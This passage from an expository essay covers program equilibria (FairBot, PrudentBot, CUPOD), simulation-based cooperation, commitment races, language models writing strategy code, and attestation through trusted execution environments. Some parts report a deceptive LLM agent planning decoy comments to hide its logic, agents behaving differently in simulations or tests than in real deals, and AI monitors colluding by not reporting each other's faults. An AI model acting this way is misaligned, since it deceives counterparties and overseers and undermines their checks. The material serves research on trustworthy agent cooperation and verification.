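| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column, but no program is best against every opponent. For any program, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every other program but not with that one.

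PrudentBot could also give principals a reason to submit programs that check their opponents. Suppose that searching for a proof lowers a program's payoff by 0.1. FairBot then gets 2.9 against another FairBot, so its principal would do better to submit CooperateBot, which gets 3 without searching. If every principal reasons this way, DefectBots can exploit the resulting CooperateBots. But CooperateBot gets nothing against PrudentBot. If more than one opponent in 30 is a PrudentBot and the rest are FairBots, FairBot has a higher average payoff than CooperateBot, even after the deduction for searching.

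### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described so far can't run on a computer. If no proof exists, an unlimited search never ends, and no general method can tell in advance whether a proof exists. Critch's version of FairBot checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters, cooperates if one shows that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

If *k* is very small, two such FairBots defect because no useful proof fits. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate once *k* is large enough. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the system can prove, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold, provided that *f*(*k*) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm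 of *k*. The logarithm appears because the proof has to include the number *k*, and the number of digits in *k* grows only logarithmically. A limit of a million characters takes only seven digits to write, so as *k* increases, the limit soon exceeds the length of the proof.

The two programs don't need to be identical or have the same limit on proof length. Critch showed that two programs cooperate if each always cooperates when it can find a proof within its limit that the other will, and if both limits are high enough. Each limit must grow with the length of the opponent's program, since a longer program takes more characters to reason about.

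Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the bounded theorem while checking a list of open problems. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Nobody yet knows how large *k* has to be, or therefore what budget two real agents would need.

The search is also slow, because going through every possible text in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as proofs get longer. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever the search order, so a program that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so an agent could perhaps send its counterpart a suggested proof along with its code. When Critch and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had shown that two such programs could finish and cooperate on an ordinary computer.

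### Why giving the benefit of the doubt backfires

FairBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues call a friendlier-looking alternative CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and also limit its proofs to *k* characters. CUPOD never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect too.

Two CUPODs with a high enough limit nevertheless defect against each other. The argument mirrors the one for FairBot. If there were a short proof that both defect, each CUPOD would find it, and both would in fact defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both programs find it.

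A longer search therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of program:

| | Limit too low for any useful proof | Limit high enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Two FairBots** | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| **Two CUPODs** | Both cooperate | Both defect |

The important difference between FairBot and CUPOD is which move requires a proof. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, whereas CUPOD defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

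CUPOD is also easy to exploit when its limit on proof length is low. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because even the simple proof that DefectBot always defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues warn that two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. That cooperation could collapse if the institutions open their procedures to each other, so the paper suggests that they adopt policies like FairBot's before revealing how they work. The same advice could apply to agents. However, FairBot also defects against opponents that would cooperate but whose code is too complex to analyse.

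### Simulating the opponent

Most current agents run on large neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. Running the network is much easier, but two programs that run each other can get stuck in an endless loop. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a way for programs to run each other without this problem.

His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. Each program in this chain has a probability ε of cooperating without simulating anything, so eventually one does, and every program above it copies the cooperation. Each chain contains 1/ε program runs on average,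 or 10 if ε is 0.1.

The program pays for this by sometimes cooperating with a cheat. In the swap, a program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4ε on average. This is less than 3 whenever ε is below one half. But a cheat can also mix its moves. Suppose the opponent ships with probability *x*. The grounded FairBot then ships with probability

*c* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*,

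because it either ships straight away or copies a simulated move. The simulated move and the real one are independent random draws, so the opponent's average payoff is

3*xc* + 5(1 − *x*)*c* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *c*) = 1 − *x* + 4*c* − *cx*.

At *x* = 1 this equals 3. After substituting the formula for *c*, the slope with respect to *x* is 3 − 5ε − 2(1 − ε)*x*. If the slope is negative at *x* = 1, the opponent gains by shipping slightly less often. Otherwise shipping every time is the best reply, because the slope falls as *x* rises and so is positive at every smaller *x*. The slope at *x* = 1 is 1 − 3ε, so shipping every time is the best reply exactly when ε is at most one third.

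| ε | Average runs per chain | Payoff from always defecting | Opponent's best reply | Payoff from best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 | Always ship | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | Always ship | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | Ship 83% of the time | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Ship half the time | 3.13 |

Oesterheld gives a higher limit of two thirds, because a program that cheats successfully gets only 4 in his version of the game. A lower ε protects the program better but makes the chain of simulations longer.

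### What simulation can achieve

With three players, the method can run out of control. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the number of runs keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues solved this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. In the first version of their method, all the programs read the same random sequence:

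1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is 0, the program makes an opening move without simulating anything.
3. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, on copies of the sequence with some of the first numbers removed. The simulated programs find smaller counts, so the process must end.
4. It treats the simulated moves as the history of a repeated game and chooses its own move accordingly, for example by punishing whoever defected first.

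A one-shot game thus becomes the last round of an imaginary repeated game. The programs can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, so a program that would cheat in the real game also cheats in the simulated earlier rounds, where the other programs can observe it. The programs run many of the same simulations repeatedly. If they store and reuse the results, the average running time is finite and grows polynomially in 1/ε, provided their rules for choosing a move are also fast.

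With a shared random sequence, these programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax payoff, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. This result covers nearly all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem and, in some games, additional ones. However, the players must also trust whoever supplies the random sequence.

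Without a shared sequence, the programs achieve less because they can't coordinate their punishments. If a player deviates with probability *q*, each of the others can independently notice with a probability of at most *q*. Cooper and colleagues showed that an outcome can be an equilibrium of these programs only if no player would gain by deviating under these conditions, whatever the value of *q*. If players would definitely lose by deviating, the outcome is achievable. The swap passes this test because an agent that cheats with probability *q*, and whose partner notices and punishes with probability *q*, gets 3 − *q* − *q*², which is always below 3.

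Their example of an outcome that fails involves three pirates who share 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who takes more than his share gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers to enforce a fair split, which leaves everyone with 9. If the first pirate cheats three quarters of the time, the other two notice independently, so they often fail to hire lawyers together, and the cheat averages more than 10 whatever punishment they choose. With a shared random sequence, the other two would notice at the same time and could enforce cooperation.

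In some games, each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. In these games, programs that simulate each other can achieve any feasible payoffs above the minimax level without shared randomness, as long as those payoffs don't require coordinated random choices. For games in general, Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation-based programs can't achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness. Exactly which ones they can achieve is still unknown.

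### When provers meet simulators

Two principals might each choose a sensible program, but of different kinds. Oesterheld checked whether such programs cooperate with each other, comparing FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Any two of these cooperate, subject to one condition concerning PrudentBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

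The argument again relies mainly on Löb's theorem. Suppose FairBot meets the grounded FairBot. FairBot ships if there is a proof that the grounded program will ship. If FairBot ships, the grounded program does too, either straight away or because it copies FairBot. So if there is a proof that the grounded program ships, it does ship, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

The condition on PrudentBot arises because the grounded FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot with probability ε. The original PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that are certain to defect against DefectBot, so it would defect against the grounded FairBot. Oesterheld therefore let PrudentBot accept an opponent that defects against DefectBot with a probability of at least θ. The two programs cooperate when θ is at most 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, PrudentBot cooperates if θ is 0.9 but defects if θ is 0.95. In the swap,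 the stricter PrudentBot would average 1.4 and the grounded FairBot only 0.9, so both would lose most of the gain from cooperating because of a small difference in strictness.

If PrudentBot's requirement meets this condition and ε is low enough, every pair of these four programs is also a program equilibrium. For the swap, "low enough" again means at most one third.

### Machine-checked proofs

These arguments are easy to get wrong when written by hand, as the gap in the bounded theorem shows. Researchers have begun to check them in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. Levine, Duclaux and colleagues (2026) formalised proof-based program games in Lean and built an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Their work includes a version of Critch's bounded theorem in a proof system designed for the purpose.

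*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a Lean 4 library of nine programs that search for proofs of limited length. People wrote the proofs of how these programs play against each other, and Lean checked them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) also covers proofs of limited length and labels every pair of programs in its experiments as proved or open. It traces the open pairs to the single question of whether a formal system can prove, in at most *k* characters, that a false statement has no proof of at most *k* characters.

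A PrudentBot with a limited search seems to face the same difficulty. Before cooperating with FairBot, it must show that FairBot would search up to FairBot's own limit without finding a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues left open whether a limited PrudentBot exists. They also left open what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, though they expect FairBot to defect and CUPOD to cooperate.

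### What the theorems assume

Lean can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but the theorem applies to real agents only if those assumptions hold for them. Barasz and colleagues say their results do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their model.

The code must be complete, meaning it includes everything that affects the agent's move. For an agent that runs on a language model, this covers the model's weights, its instructions, and any tools or remote services it uses. If an agent's program can tell a simulation from the real swap, for example by checking a clock or waiting for a message from its operator, it can ship in every simulation and keep its goods in the real swap, which earns it 5 against a grounded FairBot. Even complete code leaves a specification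 gap, and it may reveal things a counterpart can exploit.

The code must also stay the same between the exchange and the move. If an operator updates its agent in that time, even innocently, the counterpart's proof no longer applies.

Above all, the revealed code must be the code the agent actually runs, and showing this requires evidence from outside the program game, such as attestation. If a firm shows FairBot but runs DefectBot, a counterpart running FairBot cooperates because it has a valid proof that the displayed program will cooperate with it, and the firm gets a payoff of 5 by defecting.

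## What revealing code exposes, and what happens when language models do it

Revealing its code can leave an agent worse off, even if the code it shows is exactly what it runs. The code contains everything the program uses to make its choice, which may include its principal's secrets, and a counterpart can search it for weaknesses. Readable code also makes an agent's threats as believable as its promises.

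### The lowest acceptable price

Suppose the second firm now sells its sensors for money. The first firm's agent values a batch at 100 and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller accepts any offer at or above its reservation price, the lowest price at which selling is no worse than keeping the sensors. The buyer can't see this price and considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. An offer of *p* is accepted with probability *p*/100 and, if accepted, earns the buyer 100 − *p*. The buyer's expected gain is therefore *p*(100 − *p*)/100, which is highest at *p* = 50.

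If the seller's program is readable and contains the line "accept if the price is at least 40", the buyer offers 40 instead.

| Seller's reservation price | Code hidden | Code readable |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Sale at 50: seller gains 10, buyer gains 50 | Sale at 40: seller gains 0, buyer gains 60 |
| 70 | No sale | Sale at 70: seller gains 0, buyer gains 30 |

Averaged over all reservation prices, readable code raises the total gain from 37.5 to 50, because every worthwhile sale goes through. But the buyer's gain rises from 25 to 50 while the seller's falls from 12.5 to 0, so the seller would rather hide its code.

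The seller could also put a different number in its program. If it can credibly submit a program that refuses anything below 90, the buyer's best response is to offer 90, and a seller with a reservation price of 40 gains 50. But the buyer could also submit a program that never offers more than 45. If both firms do this, there is no sale, and they forgo a joint gain of 60.

Revealing code exposes a weak decision rule as well as a price. CUPOD, for example, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when it meets FairBot, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* settles the question for one proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns FairBot into CUPOD, and turns any proof that one could find into an equally long proof for the other. So if the two programs have the same limit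 on proof length, they must make opposite moves. FairBot never ships to an opponent that defects against it, so FairBot keeps its goods and CUPOD ships. FairBot gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0, although nobody designed FairBot to exploit anyone.

### Threats and the race to commit

Suppose one agent can destroy goods worth 3 to another, at a cost of 1 to itself, and demands a payment of 2 not to do so.

| | Threatener | Target |
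|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target pays | 2 | −2 |
| The target refuses and the threatener destroys the goods | −1 | −3 |

Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by destroying the goods and loses 1. An agent that is free to choose at that point won't do it, so the target can ignore the threat. But if the threatener has published a program that destroys the goods after any refusal, the target loses 3 by refusing and only 2 by paying, so it pays.

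The target can defend itself by publishing a program that never pays. A threatener that reads this program before choosing its own expects −1 from making the threat, so it does better to leave the target alone. Whichever agent commits first gets the outcome it prefers, so each has a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before studying its counterpart or thinking through the commitment. This is known as a commitment race. If both agents commit before either has read the other's program, the threatener destroys the goods and gets −1, while the target gets −3.

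Letting the programs read each other doesn't remove the problem. If one program refuses to pay anyone who threatens it and the other punishes anyone who refuses, the goods still burn, even though each program has read the other correctly.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed a way to reduce the damage without deciding who should win. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The principals look for a change to their agents' instructions that can't leave either principal worse off, however the agents would have played under the old instructions.

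For example, suppose two agents want the same delivery slot, and each can insist or yield. If both insist, each principal loses 5 in the resulting dispute.

| | Second agent insists | Second agent yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent insists** | −5, −5 | 4, 1 |
| **First agent yields** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The principals agree that if both agents insist, the carrier will give the slot to someone else, so each principal gets 0 instead of −5. They also instruct their agents to bargain as if a clash still gave each principal −5. Each principal is therefore 5 better off if the agents clash, and nothing changes if they don't.

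The second instruction is essential. In the equilibrium where both agents randomize in the same way, each insists a quarter of the time and averages 1.75. If the agents know that a clash is worth 0, each insists two thirds of the time and averages only 1.33, so both principals are worse off than when a clash was harmful. If the agents still insist only a quarter of the time, they average 2.06. Each principal is then tempted to cheat, because an agent that always insisted would average 3. This remedy therefore also relies on transparency, since each side needs to be able to check the other's instructions.

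The same idea applies to threats. A target could instruct its agent to respond to threats against a worthless token exactly as it would to threats against its goods. Threatening the token would then get a threatener paid just as often, and the goods would survive if the target refused to pay. But if the token is cheaper to destroy than the goods, threats become more profitable and the target may face more of them.

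### Paying to simulate the other player

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some payoff to do so. They showed that simulation can help both players if the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the simulated player, but in some other games it makes both worse off.

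Suppose a buyer can pay in advance or walk away, and a seller can ship or keep the goods. If the buyer pays and the seller ships, each gets 3. If the seller takes the payment and keeps the goods, it gets 5 and the buyer gets 0. If the buyer walks away, each gets 1. Without simulation, the seller would keep the goods after being paid, so the buyer walks away.

Now let the buyer pay *c* to learn the seller's actual move, including the result of any random choice. If the seller always shipped, the buyer would stop checking, and if the buyer never checked, the seller would stop shipping. In the cooperative equilibrium, both therefore randomize. Let *x* be the probability that the seller ships and *s* the probability that the buyer checks:

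- Paying without checking earns the buyer 3*x*. Checking earns it 3*x* + (1 − *x*) − *c*. These are equal when *x* = 1 − *c*.
- Shipping earns the seller 3. Keeping the goods earns it *s* + 5(1 − *s*). These are equal when *s* is one half.

If checking lowers the buyer's payoff by *c* = 0.1, the seller ships 90% of the time. The buyer then averages 2.7 and the seller 3, instead of 1 each. The buyer gains only if *c* is below two thirds. There is still an equilibrium in which the seller never ships and the buyer walks away. In the original swap, simulation by one side would not help, because the agent that simulates would keep its goods whatever it learned.

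In the harmful case, the simulated player depends on being unpredictable. Suppose the seller stores its stock in one of two warehouses, and the buyer can trade honestly or try to rob one. Honest trade gives each of them 3. Robbing the right warehouse gives the buyer 5 and the seller 0, while robbing the wrong one gives the buyer 0 and the seller 3. The seller can also refuse to deal, and then each gets 1. If the seller picks a warehouse at random, robbery earns the buyer only 2.5 on average, so the buyer trades honestly and both get 3.

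If the buyer can simulate the seller for 0.2, it can find the stock and earn 4.8 by robbing the seller. In the new equilibrium, the buyer simulates two thirds of the time and the seller agrees to deal only 10% of the time. The buyer's average payoff falls to 1.2 and the seller's to 1. The buyer would be better off if it could prove that it couldn't simulate the seller.

### Disclosing secrets only to agents that disclose theirs

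Sometimes an agent needs to prove one fact without exposing another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and Country 2 accepts or goes to war. Only Country 2 knows how strong its army is. To prove this strength, it could let inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack.

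Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong Country 2 won't accept less than 0.6, while a weak one will accept 0.2. If Country 1 offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 against a weak opponent but has to fight a strong one, which leaves it with an expected 0.2. It therefore makes the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that Country 2 is weak is above one third, and a strong Country 2 responds by going to war. A strong Country 2 would not gain by proving its strength, because Country 1 would offer just 0.6, which is what Country 2 expects from fighting, and would then attack the weak point.

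DiGiovanni and Clifton give the players commitment devices that read one another before deciding both what to disclose and how to act. In the example, the devices could agree to split the territory in proportion to each side's chance of winning and to rule out a sneak attack. Each country then saves the 0.1 that war would cost. The devices follow two rules:

1. If all the devices match the agreed set, each discloses its player's information to the others and carries out the agreed plan.
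2. If one device doesn't match, the others share information among themselves, disclose nothing to that player, and punish it.

The result is a folk theorem for games with private information. Payoffs are achievable in equilibrium if and only if they are feasible and interim individually rational. Interim individual rationality means that each player, knowing only its own secrets, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it without revealing theirs. An earlier theorem by Forges (2013), which did not allow disclosure, also required that no player could gain by lying about its secrets. The new theorem drops this condition because disclosure is verifiable, so a player can stay silent but can't prove something false. The theorem also assumes that the players share initial beliefs about one another's secrets and have a random signal they all trust.

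Like CliqueBot, these devices cooperate only with an exact set of partners. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extended Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot to handle secrets. Their program simulates its counterparts and normally discloses to those that disclose in return and carry out their part of the plan. With a small probability ε, it discloses without checking, so that the simulations eventually end. A counterpart can exploit this to gain at most *M*(1/(1 − ε)² − 1), where *M* is the highest payoff in the game. This is about 2% of *M* when ε is 0.01 and 23% when ε is 0.1.

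In practice, a counterpart that reads the program may find the secret in it before the program has decided whether to disclose anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping secrets in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment. Much like a limited monitor, the environment would release only the moves and the permitted disclosures, and it would erase its contents if a copy tried to send anything else.

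### Why a network's weights are not readable code

Most current agents have no short program to show, because their behaviour comes from a neural network's weights, which may number in the billions. A counterpart cannot use the weights and the software that runs them in the way the theorems require, even though together they form a program.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two obstacles to feeding one network's weights into another. First, a network that reads its opponent's weights needs an input large enough to hold them, and the opponent would then have to grow to read the larger network. Second, many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Reordering the units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the file but not what the network does, and a layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible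 orderings. A CliqueBot that compared weights could therefore defect against a network that behaves exactly as it does.

Proofs are unlikely to help with a network this large. To simulate it, the counterpart must either receive the weights or trust someone else to run them. Handing over the weights exposes far more than a single reservation price, because the counterpart can copy the agent and privately try millions of messages until it finds one that gets a better price.

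### Language models as programmers

An agent can instead write a short program for others to read, but people have found it hard to make good use of an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could understand such programs. They showed 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies involving chance.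 The question was easier than a real negotiation because the opponent's behaviour was fixed.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs that played each other in two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the swap. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. Each copy wrote ten versions of its program, and before writing each later version, it saw the opponent's previous program and the results. Each program also received the opponent's current code while it ran. Some copies were told simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to mislead their opponent where this would help.

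The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, according to a judge model, and only they regularly used feints, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types. In a model of a population where higher-scoring types spread, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

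One deceptive agent planned to hide that its program predicted the opponent's next move. It told its programmer, another call to the same model, to add a decoy function and comments describing a simple rule. The finished program contained neither, and a reader can see the prediction step in the code. Stronger models might hide such a step better.

In a separate test, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code. Over 20-round games, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The programs may have worked like a more flexible CliqueBot, but they could also have achieved this result without understanding any code, because the instructions suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In the main experiment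 too, programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. The models mostly adapted between matches, so the results are better evidence about repeated play than about cooperation in a single deal.

Lin and colleagues also used a language model, o4-mini, to write programs in response to an opponent's code. Their method runs each program, sends the errors and scores to the model, and asks for a revision. In three simple games where both players receive the same payoff, the programs quickly found the best joint outcome. In a harder game about collecting food together, performance fluctuated and fell in later revisions, so the researchers kept the best earlier version. These games test whether models can coordinate through code, but not whether they can trust it, because no player had any reason to deceive.

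### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaced programs with short documents in ordinary language, each setting out one player's strategy. In his game, one player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with another player or takes it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself.

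Seven of the nine strategies were conditional. One, Mirror, shares with exactly those players that would share with it. Eight strategies shared with Mirror, five with the unconditional sharer and only one with the unconditional taker. Under Glass's scoring formula, with a sum of 60, Mirror therefore scores about 59 points, the unconditional sharer 48 and the unconditional taker 40. In this game, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, which favours strategies that others recognise as cooperative.

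When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. Löb's theorem resolves this kind of circularity for FairBot, but here the judge chose to share. Unlike CliqueBot, a judge can recognise the same strategy in different words, but it may misread a cooperative strategy. The judge also effectively enforces the strategies, since no player can depart from its decision.

### What each substitute commits an agent to

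An agent built on a language model can show several things in place of its weights:

| What the agent shows | What it commits the agent to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A short program that chooses the move | The move the program outputs | Situations that its author didn't foresee |
| A prompt | The instructions the model receives | Whether the model follows them |
| A policy wrapper, which is a short program that approves or blocks the model's actions | Taking no action that the wrapper blocks | Everything the wrapper allows, and any way around it |
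| A strategy in plain language, with a judge | Whatever the judge decides the text requires | How the judge will read it |

A prompt is the weakest of these commitments. In the catering negotiations, models sometimes broke the contract first even when instructed not to. A wrapper can be a stronger commitment. In the swap, a language model could negotiate the quantities while a short program releases the shipping order only if FairBot's test succeeds. The theorems then apply to the short program, even if nobody can predict the model. But the model must have no other way to affect the deal, such as cancelling the order or choosing broken connectors.

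*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that a partial view of an agent achieves nothing if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. In that case, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomization are those of the base game, so both agents in the swap keep their goods. A displayed prompt has this flaw if the firm can secretly change the model behind it, and test results have it if the agent can distinguish a test from a real deal.

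The same paper tested intermediate levels of transparency, using eight programs that received only probabilities about which opponent they faced. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing an opponent it was willing to cooperate with. When programs required a probability of 80%, and the signals reflected how their opponents behaved, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50%, the threshold was 14%. When they required certainty, only full transparency was enough. These numbers depend on the choice of programs and give little indication of where the threshold would lie for real agents.

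The paper's main concern is that such cooperation may be unwelcome. If a company uses one AI agent to check another's work, the two could cooperate by not reporting each other's faults. The company would want its agents to know too little about each other to reach the threshold.

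## Showing that the revealed code is the code that runs

Hashes and signatures can't stop a firm from showing FairBot and running DefectBot, because neither depends on what the firm's computer is running. Querying the computer wouldn't help the counterpart either, because the firm controls the software that would answer. The evidence therefore has to come from a part of the computer that the firm doesn't control.

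Remote attestation gets this evidence from the processor. Many server processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The machine's owner can start and stop the program but should not be able to read or change it while it runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their processors, Nvidia has extended the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large models, and Amazon's cloud offers a similar service called Nitro Enclaves.

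### From source code to a session key

Suppose the second firm wants to show the first that its agent really is FairBot. They could proceed like this:

1. The second firm publishes FairBot's source code and names the exact tools that turn it into a runnable file.
2. The first firm builds the file itself. If the build is reproducible, the same source and tools always produce the same file, down to the last bit.
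3. The first firm hashes the file and keeps the result.
4. The second firm loads its own copy into a TEE. The hardware hashes the copy as it loads and stores the result, called a measurement, where the program can't alter it.
5. The program creates a new private key and public key inside the TEE. The private key never leaves.
6. The first firm sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The TEE returns a statement containing the measurement, the nonce and the new public key, signed with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
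7. The first firm checks the signature, compares the measurement with its own hash, and makes sure the nonce is the one it sent.
8. The first firm uses the new public key to set up an encrypted session, which only that running copy of FairBot can join.

Without the nonce, the second firm could run FairBot on Monday, save the signed statement, and present it again on Friday while running DefectBot. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in the Internet Engineering Task Force reference document *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a nonce shows only that the signature is newer than the nonce. The machine's state can still change immediately after signing. The session key guards against a different trick, in which the firm keeps FairBot in a TEE to answer challenges while DefectBot negotiates.

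Step 2 often fails because build tools insert dates or file locations, which change the hash without changing what the program does. If the first firm can't reproduce the file, it must trust the second firm's claim that the file came from the published source.

The software underneath the agent needs the same treatment. Birkholz and colleagues describe a machine that starts in layers. Each layer measures the next before starting it, so an untrustworthy layer can misreport everything above it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a company that builds on TEEs, reports that outsiders can't fully check these layers at the large cloud companies. It says Google publishes the firmware file that starts its protected machines but not the source code. Microsoft has published source code for its equivalent layer, but outsiders can't confirm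 that the running file came from that code.

If both agents are FairBots, each needs an attestation from the other. An attestation can reveal a weakness, such as outdated firmware, so Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a machine could ask for the other side's attestation before it sends its own. Two FairBots can't both do this, because one of them has to send its attestation first.

### What a passed check leaves open

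According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a passed check is evidence that a remote machine started with the approved software in a genuine TEE. DefectBot would pass too if somebody had approved its hash. The first firm still has to read FairBot's code, or prove something about it, to learn how FairBot will behave. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, notes that an attestation is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret the code it identifies.

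Stored data can change an agent's behaviour without changing its measurement. Suppose an agent's program reads a file of notes before each deal, and its principal adds the line "never ship to the first firm." The program's hash stays the same. Agents built on language models often keep such notes, and according to the survey, memory services and outside tools may lie beyond the protected region even when the model runs inside it. The first firm can require the measurement to cover the notes too, but then it needs a new reference value every time the notes change.

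*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system, AEGIS, that also attests behaviour, checking whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its assigned job. This may catch an agent that drifts during a long task, but in a one-shot swap the first suspicious action could be the cheating itself.

The second firm could also attest FairBot and have another agent cancel the shipment. Attestation can show that a program is running, but not that the same principal has no other program running elsewhere. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a platform that places several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single identity, but this helps only with the agents inside it. The firms could instead agree that the warehouse will accept only orders signed with the key created in step 5, though the first firm would then have to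 trust the warehouse.

Programs that use chance can also be rerun until they give the result their owner wants. In the lopsided deal described earlier, the second agent ships with probability 0.4 and gets an average payoff of 4.2. If its owner can restart the TEE unnoticed until the random draw results in keeping the goods, the average rises to 5, even though every attestation is genuine. To prevent this, the agents can each contribute a random number after both have fixed their programs, and combine the two numbers to determine the draw. Each must commit to its number before seeing the other's.

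### Two attested AI systems

Attestation doesn't require anyone to publish the model's weights. The TEE can hash them and keep them secret, so a counterpart learns that it is dealing with a particular model without receiving a copy. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this method to attach test results to a model.

In one design, an auditor sends encrypted test code and questions to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the developer sends an encrypted model. Neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score with the hashes of the model and the test. When a user later contacts the model, a TEE checks the model's hash and runs the model only if the hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the score.

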